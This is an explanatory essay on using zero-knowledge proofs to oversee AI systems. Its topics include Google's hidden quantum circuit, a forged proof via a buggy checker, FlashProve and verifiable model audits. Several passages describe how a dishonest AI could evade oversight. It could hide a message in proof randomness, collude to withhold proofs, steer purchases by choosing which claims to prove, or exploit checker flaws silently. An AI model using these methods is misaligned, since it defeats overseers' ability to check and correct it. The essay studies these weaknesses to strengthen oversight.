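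The two companies are withholding their methods so that attackers cannot use them, which is sensible while most of the internet still depends on the affected algorithms. But an overseer elsewhere then has to choose a proof system without knowing which assumptions have failed, and the AI system she is checking may rediscover the attack.

If the overseer has to rely on an assumption, she would do better to let secrecy depend on it than soundness. If hiding fails, the secret gets out, and somebody may eventually notice. But if binding fails, the overseer still sees a valid proof and 90 answers that agree with the judge, just as she would if everything were in order.

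## What hidden evidence gives an overseer and what it costs

Most overseers would rather see the evidence that a zero-knowledge proof hides. When the mathematician asked in Lean for two different numbers whose difference is zero, the answer, 3 and 5, showed her what had gone wrong. A zero-knowledge proof that such numbers exist would be just as valid but would give her no hint of the cause. She would suspect a mistake anyway in a case this simple, but the hospital manager would have no reason to. If the program for her patient list stays hidden, a proof that it meets her specification looks the same whether the program removes duplicates or returns an empty list.

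An overseer also can't use evidence she hasn't seen. If an AI system proves, without revealing the timetable, that it has found a railway timetable that needs 40 fewer trains, the railway can't run it, and its planners learn nothing that would help them with next year's. The owner of the phone masts accepts this limitation because she plans to buy the colouring once she knows it exists.

An overseer might still choose to keep the evidence hidden if it is private, if someone could use it to cause harm, or if she fears the AI system would use it to manipulate her.

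### Private evidence

Privacy is the simplest of these reasons. An employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights, but has no right to the medical records behind the verdict. Companies also have secrets. Fortune (2023) describes a zero-knowledge proof that the computer scientist Daniel Kang made for Twitter's ranking of posts. Twitter had released the code but not the model's weights, which Kang regarded as a trade secret that also contained private data. His proof can show that the ranking ran without manipulation. It doesn't show whether the ranking is fair, which outsiders could investigate more easily if they had the weights.

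Even when the evidence stays hidden, the claim itself can reveal a lot. An employer who learns that someone is unfit to work at heights can guess at a few conditions. If he also learns whether the person is fit to drive and to work night shifts, he may be able to infer epilepsy without seeing any records. This can happen even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, because the protocol doesn't limit which questions he may ask, so someone has to set that limit separately.

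### Google's hidden circuit

Quantum computing provides the fullest example of evidence that its owners thought too dangerous to publish. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that can recover the secret exponent behind an elliptic-curve key. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run it on a real key, but bitcoin and much of the internet depend on such keys, so their users need to know how large a machine could break them.

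*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced on 31 March that Google Quantum AI had cut the estimate about twentyfold. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, could break a key in a few minutes. Google kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way.

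The full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), defends the decision. It argues that the estimate has to be public because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will put off replacing their cryptography, while publishing the design would mainly help attackers. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until users can fix it, and this one will take years to fix. Publishing the estimate without evidence would have caused a different problem, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, which an unfounded alarm could damage.

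Most of the work in Shor's algorithm consists of adding points on the curve, so Google's proof concerns a circuit for one such addition. A circuit here is a list of elementary operations on qubits. The most expensive operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. Google proved its claim for two circuits. For the one designed to save qubits, the statement x is that Google holds a circuit with at most

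- 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each made of hundreds of physical ones),
- 2.7 million Toffoli gates, averaged over the test runs, and
- 17 million operations in total,

which adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs. The other circuit saves gates instead, with limits of 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

The witness w is the circuit itself. The relation is a program that examines it as follows:

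1. The program computes a hash of the circuit and publishes it. If Google ever releases the circuit, anyone can check that it is the same one.
2. It generates the 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own data, so that Google cannot choose convenient ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and compares the result with the correct sum. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate this type.
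4. It counts the qubits and gates and stops with an error if any count is over the limit.

The zero-knowledge proof shows that this program ran to the end without an error. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

The probability has to be this small because the prover generates the tests itself and can retry in private. The tests don't show that the circuit is right on every input, but Shor's algorithm doesn't need that. If 1% of the additions are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time.

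Breaking a key takes 28 such additions, each with another 196,608 gates for table lookups. The circuit that saves qubits therefore needs 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million Toffoli gates, which Babbush and colleagues round up to 90 million. The proof does not cover this last step, but the step follows a standard method that specialists can check.

The proof's final layer itself relies on elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues note the irony that a large quantum computer could forge it.

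### A valid proof of a false claim

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of its own. According to its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, Google's original verification code accepted the company's claim to have a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The real circuit used about six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it. Keegan Ryan, who led the work, had found flaws in the program that examines the circuit. They let him hide the gates from the count and get around a rule that every quantum circuit must obey.

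Ryan had found flaws in Google's program, not in the zero-knowledge proof system. The proof system correctly showed that the program had run without an error, but the program did not check quite what its designers intended. Google patched the flaws, and its scientific claim stood.

Specialists could tell that a claim of zero gates was false, but Ryan could have chosen any number. If he had claimed two million, the proof would have looked like a real advance. Because the circuit was hidden, everyone depended on the same program, and nobody who doubted the count could write a different one and count again. Google had at least published that program with good documentation, and Trail of Bits says this is the only reason Ryan could find the flaws.

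An overseer who accepts a hidden proof from an AI system has to trust the same three things that Google's readers did. The first is that the statement means what she thinks it means. Google's readers had to get from a statement about one addition to a conclusion about a whole attack. The second is that the relation tests everything that matters to her. Google's relation does not record how many gates have to run one after another, so outsiders could not work out how much faster the attack would be on a machine that runs many gates at once. The third is that the software implements the relation correctly.

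The software is a greater worry when the prover is an AI. Google's researchers had reputations to lose, and Ryan, who took less than three weeks to find flaws in the checking program, reported them. A dishonest AI system would have strong reason to search for such flaws and keep quiet about them. Some AI agents already tamper with the programs that score their work.

### Two months of secrecy

Craig Gidney, a member of Google's team, had found the improvement about a year earlier and wanted to publish it as usual. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls that others questioned whether publishing was wise, and that the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. He did not expect the secret to last the year.

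On 1 June a French researcher, Schrottenloher (2026), published circuits that nearly matched Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* explains the design in full and provides code that anyone can run. The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but fewer Toffoli gates, and they passed tests on 10,000 random inputs. They are also good evidence, independent of Google's software, that Google's claim was true.

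Schrottenloher could do this because the main idea was already public. The most demanding step in adding two points is a multiplication, and Google's team had explained an efficient way to do it in an earlier paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney admits that the team knew anyone could find the idea there. Researchers who want to hide one result may therefore have to hide others that use the same techniques.

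Accounts differ on how long the secret lasted. From Google's announcement on 31 March to Schrottenloher's preprint on 1 June is 62 days, which fits Gidney's "almost exactly two months". Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, wrote in September that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. That cannot be right if Schrottenloher was the first to match the circuits, as Gidney says he was. (Ryan's forged proof appeared within three weeks, but it revealed nothing about Google's design.)

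Other people soon beat both designs by a wide margin. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to improve a circuit for point addition. A program scored each entry by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, and every improvement became public for others to build on. By 26 July the best score had fallen from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion, less than half of Google's 3 billion.

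| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, saving qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, saving gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, saving qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, saving gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Contest, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Yes |
| Contest, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

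The contest's best circuit had an easier task than Google's because it received one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas the full attack needs both in a quantum state. Long and colleagues therefore built the adapted version in the last row, which gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. They still warn against a strict ranking, because the teams count resources differently.

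The contestants started from the same published method as Schrottenloher did. Google's circuit was hidden, so it could give them only a target to aim for. Bischoff stresses this drawback, that nobody else can use knowledge that stays hidden.

### What the claim gives away

Gidney now thinks the team should simply have published, partly because secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he estimates that wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He mentions a public challenge to improve the circuit, which its organisers were setting up as a direct result of Google's paper.

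Another reason is that knowing a solution exists can be a great help in finding it. Gidney recalls the statistician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems because he mistook them for homework. When Google announced its proof, Aaronson had similarly predicted that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew there was one.

A better protocol could not prevent this, because a zero-knowledge proof always reveals that the claim is true. Rivals learned from Google's claim that 1,175 qubits were enough, so they had a target and knew it could be reached. AI makes this information more valuable. A company might not spend a million dollars of computing on a problem that may have no solution, but it can reasonably do so after a competitor's model has proved that one exists.

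Gidney's remaining objection is that criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten. He writes that if quantum computers could already run the attack, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to run it with far fewer resources. If the prover were an AI, criminals and governments would learn from the announcement which model to steal.

The case for withholding is stronger than its result here suggests. It at first reminded Aaronson of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The security experts he most respects rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favor publishing. Their argument is good in this case, because nobody could have used the circuit during those two months. Bischoff puts the record in July at just under 100 logical qubits, less than a tenth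 of what the attack needs.

Two months would be worth much more if attackers could act at once and the repair took only weeks. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a common web server. Its developer could prove to the server's users that the flaw is real, so that they prepare to update, while the manufacturer writes a patch. Trail of Bits gives the usual practice as a wait of 30 days between the patch and the release of the technical details. A zero-knowledge proof could cover the period until then, but it is no substitute for the release. (Anthropic and OpenAI have likewise withheld the methods behind their December findings in cryptography.)

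### Limiting what a persuasive AI can convey

An overseer might also want to see less for her own protection. An AI system that is much better at persuasion than she is at resisting it could give her a correct answer that also manipulates her.

Paul Christiano made this argument in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (December 2010). He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle, with a filter that examines everything it says. If the filter lets through only valid proofs of some theorem, the genie cannot lie about the theorem. But it can choose among many valid proofs, and one of them might contain a threat or trick aimed at the reader.

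Christiano's remedy was to have the filter check the proof and report only whether it was valid, which is a single bit of information. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the timing conveys nothing. To get the proof itself, the owner can ask a series of such questions, each to a new genie. She first asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and continues until she finds the shortest length that works. She then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, then whether there is one that begins with 00, and so on. This gives her the first of the shortest proofs in alphabetical order, which no genie selected. The process takes about two questions for each bit of the proof. Christiano mentions another method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long.

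The filter checks every proof before reporting it, so a genie can cheat only by withholding a proof it knows. Christiano relied on punishment to prevent this, but his readers objected that the genies might cooperate. Suppose the shortest proof has 5,000 bits and is harmless, but the genies can also write one of 9,000 bits that contains a message. If every genie withholds the shorter proofs, the search continues to 9,000 bits and its output may then contain the message. Each genie accepts punishment for its silence because it wants the message to have its effect, which is plausible if the genies are all copies of one system with the same aim. Christiano later added a note that the scheme does not work at all.

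The danger is speculative. One reader of Christiano's companion essay, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, doubted that text could reliably take control of anyone. But a manipulative system doesn't need to succeed with every reader, and an explanation in English gives it more room to persuade than a file of Lean code does.

### What the simulator does not cover

Zero-knowledge might seem to offer a more elegant filter, because a simulator that knows only the claim can imitate the whole exchange. Suppose real exchanges led the overseer to do something reckless 30% of the time. Simulated exchanges would have to lead her to do so about as often, because otherwise her reaction would distinguish them from real ones. So the exchange can influence her only in ways that the claim alone could.

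However, this guarantee holds only if the prover follows the protocol. Cryptographers designed it to protect an honest prover's secret from a dishonest verifier, but here the prover may be dishonest. In the three-colouring protocol, the prover hashes each colour together with a random number and reveals that number when it opens the box. A 256-bit number can hold 32 characters of text. A manipulative AI system could therefore replace the random number in every box with the next 32 characters of a message, and the verifier would receive them whichever edge it picked. After 100 rounds, the system would have sent 3,200 characters, about a page. The verifier would still accept the proof, since the colours differ and the hashes match.

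The overseer can prevent this by having a program act as the verifier and reading only its verdict. But then she doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the program can read an ordinary proof, report whether it is valid and delete it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) proposes a system of this kind, in which the AI system communicates only with a checking program and only the program's verdict gets out.

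Neither the filter nor the simulator restricts which claims the system chooses to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI system to look for flaws in three products it might buy. The system finds flaws in all three but proves only that the first two have them, so the company buys the third. The system determines the purchase by withholding one proof, even though every proof it gives is sound and the company sees only the verdicts.

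A choice among a million true claims can convey 20 bits, so a series of such choices can carry a message even if each proof reveals nothing. If the system also writes the claims, it can put its message directly into their wording. The overseer should therefore write the claims herself and fix their order before she sees any answers.

The system can still withhold a proof that it could give. The 2022 essay calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, because the system could withhold answers to steer people towards the questions it wants them to ask next. The essay suggests giving problems of varying difficulty to different AI systems to find out which hold back, and committing in advance to what to ask after each possible answer. In the example of the three products, the company could also count a missing proof against a product, buying only software that the system proves free of a certain kind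 of flaw. The system could still pick the winner by supplying that proof for only one product, unless the company has another system, with different aims, that can supply the missing proofs.

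## Proving which model produced an answer

A company that asks a second AI system to check the first needs to know that the two are different models. Two services with different names could send its questions to the same cheap model, and the company could not reliably tell from the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a routing service may substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer pays for, or an attacker may tamper with the reply in transit. A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a reply while keeping the model itself secret, and this is the most developed use of such proofs on AI systems.

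### The relation

The provider first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights. The statement x then consists of C, a prompt p and an output y. The witness w consists of the secret weights W and the random number r that the provider used to lock them. The relation R(x, w) holds if

Commit(W, r) = C and F(W, p) = y

where F is the procedure that runs a model with weights W on the prompt p. Most services choose each word partly at random, so F also needs a random seed. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, specifies that the server must not choose this seed, since otherwise it could try many and keep the reply it liked best.

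Without the commitment, the proof would show only that some set of weights turns p into y. That is true of every possible reply, because anyone can build a network that always outputs y.

This relation is exact, and a computer can evaluate it, so the protocol needs no human judge. The customer can't evaluate it herself because the weights are secret, and she might not have the hardware to run the model anyway. The prover is the company that runs the model, not the model.

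### How FlashProve works

In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and several universities and companies released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for such proofs. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. The process has four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the customer downloads a file of 6.5 megabytes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one.
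2. The provider runs the model and sends the customer its reply. Neither of them has to wait for a proof.
3. Later, the provider generates proofs for many requests at once. Since the replies already exist, the GPU can process all the words of a text together instead of producing them one by one.
4. The customer checks her proof on an ordinary processor, without a GPU or the weights.

For the third step, FlashProve describes the model's run in exact whole-number arithmetic. The prover encodes the record of the run with an error-correcting code, commits to it with a hash tree and opens a few random places. Guan and colleagues used the same tools for their digit classifier, but FlashProve keeps the commitments and adds measures that hide the weights. FlashProve is an argument, so its soundness depends on the hash function, but it does not rely on elliptic curves.

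Such proofs are feasible partly because most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large matrices, and a product is much easier to check than to compute. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to do this in the 1970s. Suppose the prover claims that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and applies the claimed product to them:

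19 × 3 + 22 × 5 = 167 and 43 × 3 + 50 × 5 = 379

It then applies the two original matrices in turn. The second gives 5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 61, and the first turns these into 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379. The results agree. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a false product would almost certainly give a different result. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual way of computing the product takes 125 billion multiplications, but this check takes only 75 million. Many proof systems for neural networks use refinements of this idea, including sum-check.

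### Speed and cost

FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip when it handles 24 requests at a time. Such a batch takes about 221 to 226 seconds (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), while a single request takes about a minute. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

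Earlier systems were far slower or worked only with smaller models. In 2024, zkLLM could prove the output of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per thousand tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per thousand tokens when it works in batches.

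Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that generating a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or about 94 times as much compared with a fully loaded server. A provider that proved every reply would need dozens of chips for each one that serves customers, but proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7 to 9% to its computing bill.

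As with the spot checks of a judge's answers, proofs for a random sample of replies could be enough to deter cheating. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, and the customer asks for proofs of 90 random ones after she has received them all, there is a 99% chance that the 90 will include at least one the provider can't prove. This requires each proof to cover the whole reply.

### Gaps in what the proof covers

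Solberg, who developed the rival system Sable, points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default. It shows that the model rates that token the most likely to follow the preceding text. If the cheaper model would have chosen the same token four times out of five, the 90 proofs have only about a 60% chance of catching the provider, and the customer needs about 460 to reach 99%. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

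FlashProve also doesn't check whether the provider chose words at random in the way it promised, and it doesn't detect when the provider has cut a reply short. The prompt and reply together can be no longer than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so a contract of 1,000 clauses would not fit.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the models tested | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active per token | About 30 billion parameters |
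| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 110 to 500 megabytes |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable's proofs cover more, but each one leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is for models whose weights are already public.

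Both systems also change the model they prove things about. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and their results can depend on the order in which a chip adds them up. A proof needs an exact function, so each system replaces the model with a whole-number version. The top choice for the next token in FlashProve's version differs from that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if these differences were independent, the two versions would agree on every token of a 50-token reply only about 3% of the time. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model would therefore often be unable to prove that its replies were genuine. It can avoid this by serving customers the whole-number version, which is a slightly different model.

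In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to this and proposes checking the ordinary model instead. The provider records its calculations while it serves the customer, and the proof later confirms that a random sample of them is correct to within rounding error. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation.

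### What Lean checked

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the researchers proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge property in Lean. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers.

Customers would normally use a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such proof. The two verifiers agreed on every test, but the researchers do not promise that the protocol in their paper, the one in Lean and the running code are the same. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, and the flaws in Google's checking program show why this matters.

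No one has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. A bug in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, so the risk to the customer is small. The provider faces a greater risk, because a faulty prover might leak the model's weights.

### Origin and truth

Suppose a customer asks a model whether 8,633 is prime, and it answers "yes". FlashProve can prove that the committed model gave this answer. The proof would be valid even though 8,633 is 89 times 97, because it covers only what the model answered, not whether 8,633 is prime. Checking that requires a different relation, with the factors as the witness.

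The witness in FlashProve is the model's weights, which the developer keeps secret from the customer, rather than the knowledge that the AI system has and its overseer lacks. In a sense the weights contain everything the system has learned, but, as with the SmartVault, the developer can't tell whether an answer is honest just by having a copy of them. If the model has learned to deceive people, FlashProve proves only that the deceptive answer came from the model.

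Anthropic's examples of possible uses for these proofs are easy to misread. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, describes two of them. A developer might claim that an advanced cybersecurity model checked his software for vulnerabilities, or a company might claim that a suitable model approved its business plan. A proof would show that the model wrote "I found no vulnerabilities", but not that the software has none, or how many times the developer asked before he got this reply. Readers should also check the prompt, which is part of the proven statement, because a company could get almost any plan approved by asking the model to approve it.

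Knowing the origin is still useful because it lets people apply what they know about a model. If independent testers found that a model answers 98% of questions about contract law correctly, that figure helps a customer only if she is using the same model. At present, the testers can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves. A commitment would link the tested model to the served one, since the test answers and the later replies would both come with proofs for the same commitment, C.

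A developer might use FlashProve on its own servers for similar reasons. Although the developer knows its model's weights, it may not be able to tell whether an intruder has changed what a server sends out.

### Proving that a model passed a test

A proof can also include the test itself. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 questions and a grading program G that outputs 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for any other. The statement is that the model committed to in C gives acceptable replies to at least 990 of them:

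G(F(W, q₁)) + G(F(W, q₂)) + … + G(F(W, q₁₀₀₀)) ≥ 990

The witness again consists of the weights and the random number used to commit to them. The grader could be an answer key or a safety classifier, which is a neural network trained to recognise dangerous replies. A classifier needs its own commitment, or at least public weights, because otherwise the developer could substitute one that passes everything.

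In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of proof for evaluations of a model's accuracy, bias and safety. A zkSNARK is a SNARG that is also zero-knowledge and a proof of knowledge. Developers of closed models publish such results, and outsiders usually have to trust them. With a proof, the developer can't run the test on a better model than the one it committed to, drop the questions that went badly or round up the score.

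The auditor doesn't have to see the weights or even the replies. That could be valuable if the questions are requests for help making a chemical weapon. She would learn that the classifier passed all the replies without anyone having to send her instructions that might work.

As with the locked boxes, the auditor should choose her questions after the developer commits to its model. If the questions are public before then, the developer can train the model on them, and a high score will be genuine but mean little. The auditor also needs to fix the random seed, or the developer can run the test 20 times and prove only the best result.

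A test of 1,000 questions would be practical, since the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one H100 if each question and its answer filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. Multiple-choice questions suit FlashProve especially well because its default proof checks a single token, which can be the whole answer.

### Why the classifier sets the limit

The classifier can be wrong even when every such proof is valid. Suppose one reply in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Out of a million replies, 1,000 are dangerous and 100 of those pass, and each of the 100 can come with a valid proof that the classifier returned "pass".

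The error rate can be much higher if someone tries to fool the classifier, as with the network that stood in for the lawyer. The developer needs a copy of the classifier to generate the proof, and could train the model against that copy. The auditor can prevent this by keeping the classifier secret until the developer has committed to the weights. But this works only once for each classifier, and the developer may have trained against similar ones.

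Hiding the replies makes these mistakes harder to find. If a model answered a dangerous question in a simple code, a person reading the reply might notice something odd, but an auditor who received only a proof about the hidden reply would see only "pass". An auditor who is allowed to see the replies would therefore do better to ask for proof of which model produced them and read a sample herself.

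Audits can also cover how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves the outcome of a training run in zero knowledge. The same system can support audits for fairness, safety and membership (whether particular records were in the training data). The experiments used made-up numbers as inputs, so they measured the resources the proofs required, not whether an audit would identify an unsafe model. Each commitment holds a single number and relies on an elliptic curve, which is a poor choice against a very capable AI system.

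### Limits on AI development

Anthropic also suggests that proofs of inference could help check compliance with rules that slow AI development, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. The uses Razzaq lists include confirming that a company's chips are serving customers and enforcing a rule that companies may serve only approved models.

The rule about approved models is the easier one to check. A regulator could keep a list of commitments to models that have passed its tests, pose as an ordinary customer, and ask for proofs of some of the replies. This would catch a company that served an unapproved model to the public, but not one that reserved such a model for its own staff or for a few customers who never ask for proofs.

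To check how a company uses its chips, the regulator could require a committed log of every prompt and reply, then demand proofs for a random sample. The company could invent prompts to fill the log, but it would still have to run the model on them to get replies that pass. If the log accounted for only half of the chips' capacity, the company would have to explain the other half. For 10,000 busy chips, proving one reply in a thousand would take roughly 700 to 950 more chips.

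This scheme's weakness is that the proof doesn't show where or when the computation took place. Song points out that it shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, whichever chip produced it. A company could answer its customers from an undeclared data centre and train a new model on the declared chips. Inspectors would therefore still have to find and count the chips, and monitor what goes in and out of each building.

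A regulator with inspectors on site may also have an option that takes less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses recomputation, in which someone independent runs the same calculation again. This takes about as much computation as the original run, instead of 70 to 95 times as much, but the company has to trust whoever does it with the weights, and the check has to allow for small rounding differences.

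Proofs of inference don't cover training, which most proposed limits apply to. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab presented work at the same workshop on extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in training. Such a proof could show that a particular model came from a training run within the limit, but it could not rule out that the developer has a larger model it never committed to.
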